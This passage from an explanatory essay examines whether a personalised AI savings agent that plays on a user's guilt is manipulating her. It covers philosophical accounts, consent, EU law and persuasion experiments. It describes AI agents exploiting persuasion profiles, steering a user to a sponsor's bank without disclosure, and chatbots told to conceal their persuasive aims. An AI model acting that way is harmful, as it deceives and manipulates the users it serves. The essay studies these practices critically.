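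A looser definition counts any influence that works by non-rational means as manipulation. It covers Janice's father, but it also covers a man who dresses up for a job interview, since one good suit is poor evidence of what he will be like at work. Few people would say he manipulates the interviewer. We could exclude him by allowing that some appeals to appearance or emotion are rational, but then we would need to know which ones, and that is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

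### Influence that causes faulty beliefs and emotions

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

On this account, the details of Maya's case matter. She promised her mother that she would build an emergency fund, so a little guilt about neglecting it may be appropriate. But the agent has never spoken to her mother, so it has no good evidence that her mother would be sad about a pair of headphones. And if Maya comes to feel that buying anything for herself is selfish, her guilt is out of proportion to a week's delay in her savings plan.

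Noggle's supporters disagree about who sets the standard. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's own account as influencer-centred. On such an account, Janice's father may not be manipulating her, because he sincerely believes that she ought to feel extremely guilty. Software has no opinion about how guilty Maya ought to feel, so we would have to use the company's opinion or decide from the facts.

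Nagging is a problem for both standards. A teenager asks for a new phone forty times a day until his father buys it. The father has no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. He is tired of being asked. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover such pressure, arguing that it works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. But the father might sensibly decide that some peace is worth buying the phone, and the teenager would still have manipulated him.

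### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method shows her any reasons she has to do so. He would have chosen it even if it showed her none. He may still care a great deal whether she has such reasons. For example, a parent may be certain that a small child should go to bed and still use whatever trick gets her there. Klenk calls this manipulation but suspects that it is often permissible.

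This definition is easier to apply to software than the others. An algorithm that tries different messages and keeps the ones that sell most has no intentions, so some philosophers would deny that it can manipulate anyone, while others would say it manipulates in a looser sense. On a view like Klenk's, we can ask how much care went into its influence. A company that lets its agent choose messages only by their success rate has not cared whether those messages show Maya any reasons.

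The definition is probably too broad. It covers a host who plays lively music to get his guests dancing and doesn't care whether the music shows them a reason to dance, but he isn't manipulating them in any ordinary sense. The definition may also be too narrow. Janice's father might think that only guilt will make her appreciate her parents' fear as a real reason to stay at home. He would then care about showing her a reason, so his behaviour wouldn't count as manipulation under the definition, although Klenk says it is.

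Some philosophers conclude that no definition of manipulation will cover every case. Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, identifying what is troubling about a particular influence often matters more than agreeing on a definition. Much of what is troubling about Maya's agent comes from its record of what works on her.

### How a persuasion profile works

Such a record is a persuasion profile, and *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) distinguishes two ways to build one. A company can use a questionnaire to ask people what tends to influence them, or it can observe how they respond to different appeals.

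In *Persuasive Messages*, Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014) used a questionnaire to score how susceptible people were to appeals such as expert authority, their own earlier commitments and the behaviour of others. The researchers then sent them text messages about eating fewer unhealthy snacks, using the best-fitting appeal for some people and the worst-fitting for others. They note that demographics don't usually predict which appeals work on someone, so a system has to ask people or observe their behaviour.

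In *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (2012), Kaptein and van Halteren built profiles of users from their behaviour. The 1,129 users wore activity monitors and were supposed to upload the data regularly. Those who forgot received an email, which could contain a sentence appealing to expert advice, the number of other participants, or the chance they might miss. The system counted an appeal as successful if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening the email.

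The system estimated the success rate of each appeal for each person by combining that person's responses with everyone else's:

$$\text{estimated success rate} = \frac{k + M\mu}{n + M}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the person has received the appeal and $k$ is the number of times it worked. $\mu$ is the average success rate for other people, and $M$ is the weight given to that average. If $M$ is 10, the average counts as much as ten observations of the person herself.

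Suppose Maya's agent used this method with $M = 10$. Across all users, 40% respond to charts of what their savings could earn and 30% respond to reminders of family promises, so the agent starts with charts. Maya ignores four charts but drops a purchase after both of the reminders she receives. The estimate for charts falls to (0 + 4)/(4 + 10), or 29%, and the estimate for reminders rises to (2 + 3)/(2 + 10), or 42%. After only six messages, the agent favours the reminders, which rely on guilt.

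However, it doesn't use guilt every time. For each appeal, the system that Kaptein and van Halteren built draws a random success rate from the range that the evidence makes plausible, then sends the appeal with the highest draw. This gives less-tested appeals a chance, so the system learns about people partly by experimenting on them. Some of these experiments may do harm, since appeals to authority were counterproductive for up to 35% of people in earlier work that Kaptein and van Halteren cite.

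A music service that learns Maya's tastes can use them to suggest songs, but they are little help in selling her insurance. A persuasion profile has more uses because it records how to influence her rather than what she wants. The same entry about her mother could be used to discourage Maya from buying the headphones ("She would be sad to hear the fund had slipped") or to encourage her ("She always says you should treat yourself").

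When Maya answers a question to get help, the company can therefore use her answer to influence her for any purpose. Suppose the form had asked, "What helps you stick to a plan?" and she had ticked "Not wanting to let people down". She would have told the company how to help her save, but also how to sell her things. The company wouldn't need to tell her about the second use, and might well prefer not to, because telling her could make its sales appeals less effective.

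### Four versions of Maya's case

The following versions of Maya's case differ in what she agreed to. In all of them, the agent chooses its remarks purely by what has worked on her before.

In one version, Maya asks for a push to save after the company has told her that the agent may use guilt. In another, she asks for the push but doesn't know how the agent will do it, which is close to what happened with her form. In the sponsored version, she agrees to "personalised support", and the agent tells her that her mother would sleep better if the fund were in an account at a particular bank. Maya doesn't know that the bank pays the company for each new customer. In the last version, she asks for a push to save and adds, "Never tell me which method you're using, or I'll start resisting it."

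The table shows whether the agent's method is manipulative on each account.

| What Maya agreed to | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty beliefs and emotions | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A push to save, knowing that it may involve guilt | No | Only on the loose definition | If the guilt is excessive or the remark is false | Yes |
| A push to save, without knowing the means | Yes | Only on the loose definition | If the guilt is excessive or the remark is false | Yes |
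| "Personalised support" that promotes a sponsor | Yes | Only on the loose definition | Yes | Yes |
| A push to save by a method she asked not to be told | Yes | Only on the loose definition | If the guilt is excessive or the remark is false | Yes |

The sponsored version is manipulative on Noggle's account, even if the guilt is mild. Maya has no reason to feel that she is letting her mother down by using a different bank, and she will naturally assume that nobody has paid for the advice.

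Her consent doesn't change any of the verdicts. On the hidden-influence account, whether the company manipulates her depends on what she knows. Using guilt is not manipulative when she knows about it, and that would still be so if she had refused and the company had openly used guilt anyway. The method she asked not to be told about is manipulative, although she plainly asked for it.

The company therefore has to defend the fifth premise by arguing that consent stops a manipulative method from being wrong, since it can't easily argue that consent changes what the agent is doing.

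### The argument that consent removes the wrong

The argument can be set out like this:

1. Manipulating someone is wrong because it interferes with her control over her own decisions.
2. She can waive her claim against this interference.
3. Maya waived it when she asked for a push to save.

Therefore the agent doesn't wrong her by playing on her guilt.

Sarah Buss disputes the view that manipulation is wrong because it interferes with people's control over their decisions. She argues that it usually leaves them to make their own choices, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so the wrong may lie in operating a person like a machine. It is less clear whether Maya can make this acceptable by agreeing to it, though people agree to something similar when they let a surgeon anaesthetise them.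 Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. If that is right, Maya's consent doesn't make excessive guilt any less of a mistake, although she may be entitled to risk it.

People can plausibly waive their objection to manipulation, since they can consent to much more serious things. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a patient who chooses experimental surgery that might cure her or kill her. The surgeon seems to do nothing wrong by operating. People also pay to have a conjuror mislead them or a film make them cry. There may be limits to what consent can make acceptable, and Hyams (2011) makes a rights-based case for them in *When consent doesn't work*. But it would be surprising if people could never consent to mild manipulation, such as a guilt trip.

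The weakest step is the claim that Maya waived her objection when she asked for the push. Someone who consents to an end doesn't thereby consent to every means of reaching it. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to get her to the airport by six hasn't agreed to let him drive through red lights. A defender might answer that the passenger has agreed to the usual means, including some fast driving. By that standard, Maya has agreed to reminders and praise, but not yet to remarks chosen using a record of her emotional reactions. If such records become common and people know about them, a request like hers may come to permit these remarks too.

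Consent is also a problem for methods that work only if they stay hidden. Valid consent has to be informed, so Maya has to know roughly what she is agreeing to, but telling her that much may stop the method from working.

Medical trials offer a way round this problem. In a blind trial, patients agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a dummy pill. Their consent can be valid because they know both possibilities and the risks of each. Maya could similarly approve a list of methods and ask not to be told which one the agent uses on a particular evening. If guilt is on the list and she understands how the agent would use it, she has consented to it. If she only says "any method", she may have no idea that the agent will bring up her mother.

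Consent also can't excuse manipulation if the company obtained that consent through manipulation. If the agent made Maya feel so guilty about her spending that she asked it to use more guilt, most philosophers would regard her consent as invalid.

### A smoker who asks for manipulation

The best case for the fifth premise is someone who knowingly asks to be manipulated. Suppose a smoker who has failed to quit six times asks an old friend to do whatever it takes, including making him feel guilty and exaggerating. For the next three months, she mentions his daughter whenever he reaches for a cigarette and tells him his coat stinks when it barely smells. He quits. If he later discovered that his coat had barely smelled, he would probably laugh, and it would be odd for him to say she wronged him.

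Her methods are manipulative on several of the accounts, and some of them were hidden from him at the time. A philosopher who thinks manipulation is always somewhat wrong could say that his health outweighs the wrong. This view fits a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Irving seems justified, but it would have been better to find another way, which suggests that his manipulation was still somewhat wrong.

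The difference is that Tonya hadn't asked Irving to do this. Guilt is unpleasant, so the smoker's friend might also have done better with a kinder method. But a dentist should prefer a painless treatment too, and a patient who agreed to a painful one has no complaint against her. The smoker's consent seems to remove the wrong, though the guilt is still unpleasant.

A public campaign against smoking can't rely on consent in this way. Wilkinson's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* describes an advertisement funded by California's Department of Health Services. A man at a black-tie event lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman walks towards him, the cigarette wilts, and she leaves. The advertisement links smoking to impotence, and perhaps some viewers quit because of it. But they hadn't asked anyone to play on their fears, so its defenders have to justify it by its truth or its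 benefits.

The smoker's case does show that the fifth premise can be true. If Maya understands that the agent will use guilt and asks it to, the agent may play on her guilt about her savings without wronging her. Her sister could still think it a bad idea. The same applies if Maya approves a list that includes guilt and asks not to be told when the agent uses it.

Much of what makes the smoker's case convincing is missing from other versions of Maya's. The smoker told his friend which methods she could use, she gains nothing if he quits, and he can call it off at any time. If she later used his guilt about his daughter to get a loan out of him, she couldn't defend herself by saying that he had asked for manipulation. The company can't use that defence either when its agent promotes the sponsor's bank. And when Maya doesn't know which methods the agent uses, she has asked for help without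 giving it the permission that the smoker gave his friend. The fifth premise doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to influence that she has consented to.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, with the same condition about significant harm.

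These bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They cover techniques that are designed to distort behaviour or have that effect, so a company can't escape them by showing that its software found the technique by itself. But making Maya feel bad about headphones would hardly count as significant harm. The sponsored version might cause it if the agent talked her into an account that lost most of her savings.

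The article has no general exception for people who have consented. The Act's preamble says that the bans shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, and gives the patient's explicit consent as an example of the standards such treatment has to meet. It adds that common, legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

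In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans. One of their examples of manipulation is sending highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data, when this leads to significant harm. The guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the system is transparent and users can control it. They also use consent to help distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because people who have agreed to an influence are usually aware of it and free to resist it.

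The guidelines discuss a case like the smoker's, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. According to the guidelines, this is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. They permit the chatbot because of its effects, whereas the smoker's request justified what his friend did.

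### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban traders from designing or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would apply to every trader with an online interface, while the similar rule in the existing Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. The proposal also lists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, which the Commission could extend. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU.

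Article 10 doesn't require significant harm, so it might cover the sponsored version of Maya's case even if she lost very little. Much would depend on how courts interpreted "manipulate", which philosophers have not managed to define. Like the AI Act's ban, this prohibition doesn't mention consent.

The proposal's specific rules on personalisation would protect Maya less. Article 12 would ban advertisements targeted by profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the trader uses specially protected data, such as health data. Maya is an adult, and a record that guilt works on her probably isn't specially protected. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 doesn't include one. Article 13 would restrict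 personalised prices only for minors and vulnerable consumers.

Early reactions are mixed. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but want parts of the text clarified, and they leave open how well it would protect consumers from AI agents. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much for users to do themselves.

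As of early December 2026, the Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text, and its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

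## Experiments on personalised influence and on disclosing it

Much of the worry about Maya's agent depends on whether its record of what works on her makes it more persuasive. If the agent would influence her just as much without that record, the company gains almost nothing by invading her privacy. Researchers have measured how much personal information adds to an agent's influence and whether people resist that influence better when they know about it.

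### Two political experiments that seem to disagree

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people had short online debates with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic demographic information about its opponents, it changed their opinions more often than human debaters did.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that personal information made little difference to persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after.

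The researchers personalised the models in three ways. In the first, they put the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it into the prompt. In the second, they trained the model on conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age and political party. In the third, a reward model used all of this information to choose the most persuasive of several draft replies.

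On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the models' effect on people's opinions (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Models without personal information moved opinions by 8.5 points, so personalisation increased their effect by about 5%. It added no more than 1 point in any experiment. The table compares personalisation with other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

| Change to the model | Points added to its effect |
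|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive draft (openly available models) | 2.32 |

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so using personal information added roughly as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. The prompts and training that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

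The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Suppose a human debater moves opinions by 6 points, a model without personal information by 8, and the same model with personal information by 8.5. The personalised model then moves opinions 2.5 points more than the human, but only half a point of this comes from personalisation. To isolate that half point, researchers have to compare the model with and without personal information. Salvi and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without personal information, but each of their comparisons with human debaters involved only 300 people, far too few to detect an effect of half a point on a 100-point scale.

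The tasks differed too. A profile may add little to a long conversation, because users can reveal personal information as they talk. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that she opposes a tax because she is a nurse on a low wage. The strength of people's opinions may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) notes that, in the debates, personalisation worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones.

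*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, although results varied widely between studies. This gives reason to doubt that models are generally more persuasive than people. But only the study by Salvi and colleagues used personalisation, so the average provides almost no evidence about its effect.

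### Donations to charity

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* because people can report a new opinion in a survey without giving anything up. In two experiments with 658 and 642 people in the United States, each participant read six short posts appealing for money for cancer charities, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Human writers wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different reader.

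In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, a personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus on average and a generic post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Posts aimed at the wrong kind of reader did worse in the first experiment and no better than generic ones in the second, so an agent with a mistaken profile of Maya might lose some influence over her.

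These posts resemble leaflets more than conversations, and the writers tailored them to 24 broad groups rather than to individuals. Still, as Hackenburg and colleagues also found, personalisation had a small benefit at best.

### Tailored arguments about three companies

An experiment on investment advice found a much larger effect. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested style-based and context-based personalisation separately. The 240 participants, all adults in the United States who had invested in the stock market, ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an agent for up to ten minutes, and then ranked them again. The task had no correct ranking. The companies were real but anonymous, and participants saw market data and arguments for and against each one.

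The agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, argued for one of six possible rankings and presented it as its own judgement. The software had assigned the rankings in rotation, regardless of the participant's views.

Participants had already filled in questionnaires about their personality, circumstances and values. For half of them, the agent matched its style to their personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extroverts. Separately, for half of them, it tied every reply to a fact about their lives, such as their job, income or household, and appealed to their values. It might tell someone who valued security that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

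Everything else was the same for all participants. The agent announced its ranking, defended its first choice, compared that with its second and its second with its third, and then summed up. It used only the evidence participants could see. It reminded them that the decision was theirs and never asked them to change it.

The researchers measured the distance between two rankings $x$ and $y$ by adding up how many places apart each company was:

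$$F(x,y) = \sum_{s \in \{A,B,C\}} \left| \text{pos}_x(s) - \text{pos}_y(s) \right|$$

If a participant ranks the companies B, A, C and the agent argues for A, B, C, then A and B are each one place away from their position in the agent's ranking, so the distance is 2. The largest possible distance is 4. A participant's movement towards the agent is the distance before the conversation minus the distance after it.

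| Result | Circumstances ignored | Circumstances used | Style not matched | Style matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Average movement towards the agent | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Felt influenced (out of 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
| Thought the agent's ranking was right (out of 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.35 |

Tailoring the arguments to people's circumstances made them much more likely to reconsider and moved them closer to the agent's ranking. Matching their style had no reliable effect. More people changed their ranking when the style matched, but this could be chance given how many outcomes the researchers tested, and on average these people moved no closer to the agent's ranking.

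People noticed when the agent used their circumstances, rating its use of information about them at 5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39 in the other groups. They also felt more influenced. But Rahman and colleagues detected no change in how people rated the agent's quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness, or in their willingness to use it again. A company that monitored only these ratings would have missed the effect on people's decisions.

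The agent also influenced people who doubted it. Those who started furthest from its ranking were less inclined to think it was right, but they moved towards it the most, partly because they had more room to move. People with less investment experience felt more influenced, though the evidence that they changed their decisions more is weaker.

The agent's influence can't be explained by its having found the ranking that suited the user, because it would have used her age to argue for any of the six rankings, depending on which one the software had assigned. This is a reason to doubt that a tailored argument is simply a better argument, even though age is relevant to the choice, since someone about to retire has less time to wait for a company to grow.

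Other results make the effect look smaller. An agent with neither kind of personalisation still led 26.7% of people to change their ranking. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company. The gap between the agent's first and last choices widened by 27.6 points when it used participants' circumstances and by 27.4 when it didn't. These ratings varied so much between people that the experiment could have missed a difference of several points, but one might expect an effect as large as the one on rankings to appear here too.

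Participants noticed the matching of style much less than the use of their circumstances, so stronger matching might have worked. Ten minutes is also a short time to test the effect of style, since people in the four-week trials by Kirk and colleagues grew more attached to friendlier chatbots over time.

The investment experiment may have found a larger effect than Hackenburg and colleagues did because it used stronger personalisation. Every agent had the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, which is much of what counted as personal information in the political experiments. The tailored agent also had to include a fact about the participant's life in every reply. Another possible reason is that people may change their minds more easily about three similar companies than about a political issue.

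Nobody invested any money, so the effect on real savings could be smaller. But the participants were in much the same position as Maya. They had knowingly answered questions about themselves, and nobody had told them that the agent would use the answers to persuade them.

### Personal references that made an agent less persuasive

Personal references can also weaken an argument. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether an imaginary city should approve a budget experts had recommended to cover the risks of a new flood barrier. An agent then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. For some participants, it also explained its points through their work, studies or hobbies, so a keen cook might get a cooking analogy.

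The neutral agent without personal references reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding personal references made the drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, and adding warmth instead had the same effect. An agent with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. Neither personal references nor warmth, alone or together, detectably affected decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the agent.

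The results probably differ from those of the investment experiment because a person's income affects how much financial risk she can afford, whereas a comparison with cooking adds no information about floods. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments, or that people may have seen them as an attempt to persuade, but they didn't test either explanation.

So an agent doesn't gain influence just by mentioning personal details. The application behind Maya's agent chooses details based on what has stopped her from buying things before. None of these experiments tested an agent that had spent weeks learning from one person's reactions, so we can't use them to estimate how much influence her agent gains this way.

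### AI labels and persuasive intent

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this kind of disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive.

In the last week of July, 1,500 people in the United Kingdom talked with a chatbot they understood to be working for a campaign. It argued for one of 60 policies, which the researchers chose because chatbots had argued for them persuasively before. The researchers prompted it to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone. It had no profile of the participants, so its persuasion was not personalised, although it could respond to what they wrote.

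One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both stating that they were talking to an AI. A third group saw a longer card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including its aim, its method and the order to conceal that aim. Their banner repeated that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by 6.3 when people could read the chatbot's aim and instructions. The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group, including the group that saw no label, said they had talked to one.

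People who had read the instructions found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, and more often thought of objections while reading its messages. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

A smaller change of opinion isn't necessarily better judged. If the chatbot's facts were correct, some people may have dismissed good reasons because they distrusted the source. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that this same prompt made models more persuasive but less accurate, so some distrust was reasonable.

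The experiment also can't show which part of the disclosure worked. Most people would be suspicious of a chatbot told to hide its aim, whatever that aim was. A company that gave no such order would have less to disclose, and its disclosure might reduce the chatbot's influence by less than half.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model than an AI label. Under those rules, political advertisements must name their sponsor, and people who see an advertisement targeted with personal data must be able to find out how it was targeted. The rules don't apply to chatbots, which can comply with Article 50 by disclosing that they are AI, without revealing what they are meant to achieve.

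Disclosing only that a message is personalised may not be enough either. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Sandra Matz and others in which a message still persuaded people who knew that a language model had tailored it to their personality.

### Warnings during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings shown during conversations with an agent. The interface, DISARM, identifies manipulative tactics in the agent's messages, such as flattery or appeals to authority, and explains which hidden incentive each tactic may serve.

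In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from an agent that secretly pursued a harmful objective. Beliefs shifted towards that objective 78% less among people who had DISARM than among people without it. People with DISARM also considered the agent less ethical and less reliable, and its advice more biased.

The two experiments involved different agents and beliefs, so they don't show that warnings during a conversation work better than a card beforehand. Smith and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about an early version. These people noticed short labels under the agent's messages and opened them for details, but rarely used a panel beside the conversation that listed every tactic so far. One had sensed pressure from the agent without being able to tell how it worked, and said the labels "made it more apparent".

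The researchers knew the agent's hidden objective because they had assigned it. A warning system for Maya's agent would have to discover any hidden objective or rely on the company to disclose it.

### Hidden sensing of heart rate and pupils

An agent can also adapt to information that people don't know they are giving. In Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about the sensing after the second conversation.

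Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. The researchers left out three conversations in which the person started with a neutral opinion.

These results don't show that the chatbot could read people's emotions. The measurements were crude, and they came with extra instructions that could have changed the replies in other ways. For example, the chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the measurements. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because there were only 24 participants.

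After the disclosure, the chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so Wei and colleagues can't separate its effect from the effects of people being more tired and more used to the chatbot by then. They also found no clear sign that people's opinions moved less after the disclosure, even though people rated the chatbot as less persuasive.

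One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". If Maya knew only that her agent used past chats to personalise its replies, she would be in a similar position when it mentioned her mother.

### What a user would have to be told

Maya's consent can be informed even if the agent goes on influencing her, just as a patient who understands what an anaesthetic does will still fall asleep. So the persuasion that remained after disclosure does not prove that people lacked information. The experiments are more useful for identifying which information matters to people, because people responded differently when they had it.

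Maya already knows that her agent is an AI. To give informed consent, she would also have to know what the agent is trying to get her to do, what information about her it uses to do this, how it uses that information, and who benefits. She doesn't need to know technical details such as embeddings or context windows.

The company could write: "We have told the agent to discourage you from spending. It uses the arguments that have stopped you before, including reminders of your promise to your mother. Nobody pays us when you follow its advice." Maya asked for a push to save, so she would learn little from the first sentence, but the second would probably surprise her. If a bank were sponsoring the advice, the company would have to replace the last sentence with one that names the bank and discloses the payment.

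Maya should see this before she agrees, but the agent could also put a short label under a remark when it uses the record, such as "Chosen because similar reminders have worked on you". The label would let her connect what she agreed to with what the agent is doing, but it might also make the reminder less effective. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, about half of the chatbot's influence remained after disclosure, but that chatbot relied on facts. Knowing why the agent chose an appeal to guilt might weaken its effect on Maya by more than half, or not at all.

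### The missing experiment

None of the persuasion experiments described here randomly assigns people to state their preferences or not, and then measures how much an agent influences them. In the closest study, by Zheng and colleagues, people who had first answered questions accepted more of an assistant's faulty replies. But that assistant wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and people's answers also changed its replies.

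Asking users for their preferences could strengthen an agent's influence, because Zhang and colleagues found that people trust an agent more when it respects their stated limits. Asking could also weaken that influence, because a question such as "May the agent use guilt?" might make people wary of attempts to make them feel guilty.

An experiment could test this with an agent that argues for a randomly assigned choice, like the one in the investment experiment. Some participants would talk to it straight away. Others would first fill in a form like Maya's, and the agent would follow their answers. A third group would fill in the same form, but the software would discard their answers without telling them until the end. Some participants could also answer a question about guilt, to find out whether it works as a warning.

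The most informative group would be the people who filled in the form but whose answers the software discarded. They would talk to the same agent as people who got no form, so any difference in influence would have to come from being asked. Suppose 35% of people without a form changed their ranking, compared with 45% of those whose answers were discarded. The form would then have made people easier to influence without giving them any control over the agent, and the company could no longer treat it simply as a way of finding out what they want.

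## What else is needed besides asking

A company can use a form to learn what a user wants and still treat them badly. Researchers disagree about what else is needed, largely because they disagree about how much weight users' answers deserve.

### Letting the user decide

The case for giving Maya the final word goes back to John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Maya also knows her debts, her temper and how much nagging she can stand better than a company that has only a few weeks of her chats. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, suggest that Mill's principle could permit personalisation as long as it harms nobody else.

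Ignoring Maya's preferences wouldn't make the agent neutral either, because somebody has to choose its defaults. Kirk and colleagues complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because developers have often trained models on the judgements of fewer than 100 people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a group in which 60% like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications. A model trained on the group's average preference would be direct with everyone.

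This is a good reason to let Maya choose her agent's manner, but a weaker defence of the remark about her mother. Mill's principle limits what others may do to stop Maya from acting as she likes, but it doesn't justify everything a company does to her after she fills in a form. Mill also thought a passer-by may hold a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, Maya doesn't want to lose her flat, even if she wants praise for the letter to her landlord.

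It is also hard to say when personalisation harms nobody else. Maya's case already involves her mother. An agent that confirms one man's political opinions may do no noticeable harm, but Kirk and colleagues worry that millions of such agents could divide a society.

### Letting the user decide within limits

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose three tiers of limits. They distinguish restrictions (what an agent must not do) from requirements (what it must do).

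| Tier | What it covers | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Content that is very likely illegal, such as threats of violence | Lawmakers, while the model's provider has to build in the restriction |
| Two | A company's own restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several views on a contested subject | The model's provider or the company that builds the application |
| Three | The user's preferences | The user |

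A choice in a lower tier can't override one in a higher tier. Suppose the company behind Maya's agent rents its model from a provider, and she asks for an agent that swears at her about her spending and sends her landlord violent threats. The law forbids the threats, so the provider has to block them, and neither the company nor Maya can allow them. The provider allows swearing, but the company doesn't, so Maya can't have that either. She can still choose sarcasm, because nobody above her has ruled it out.

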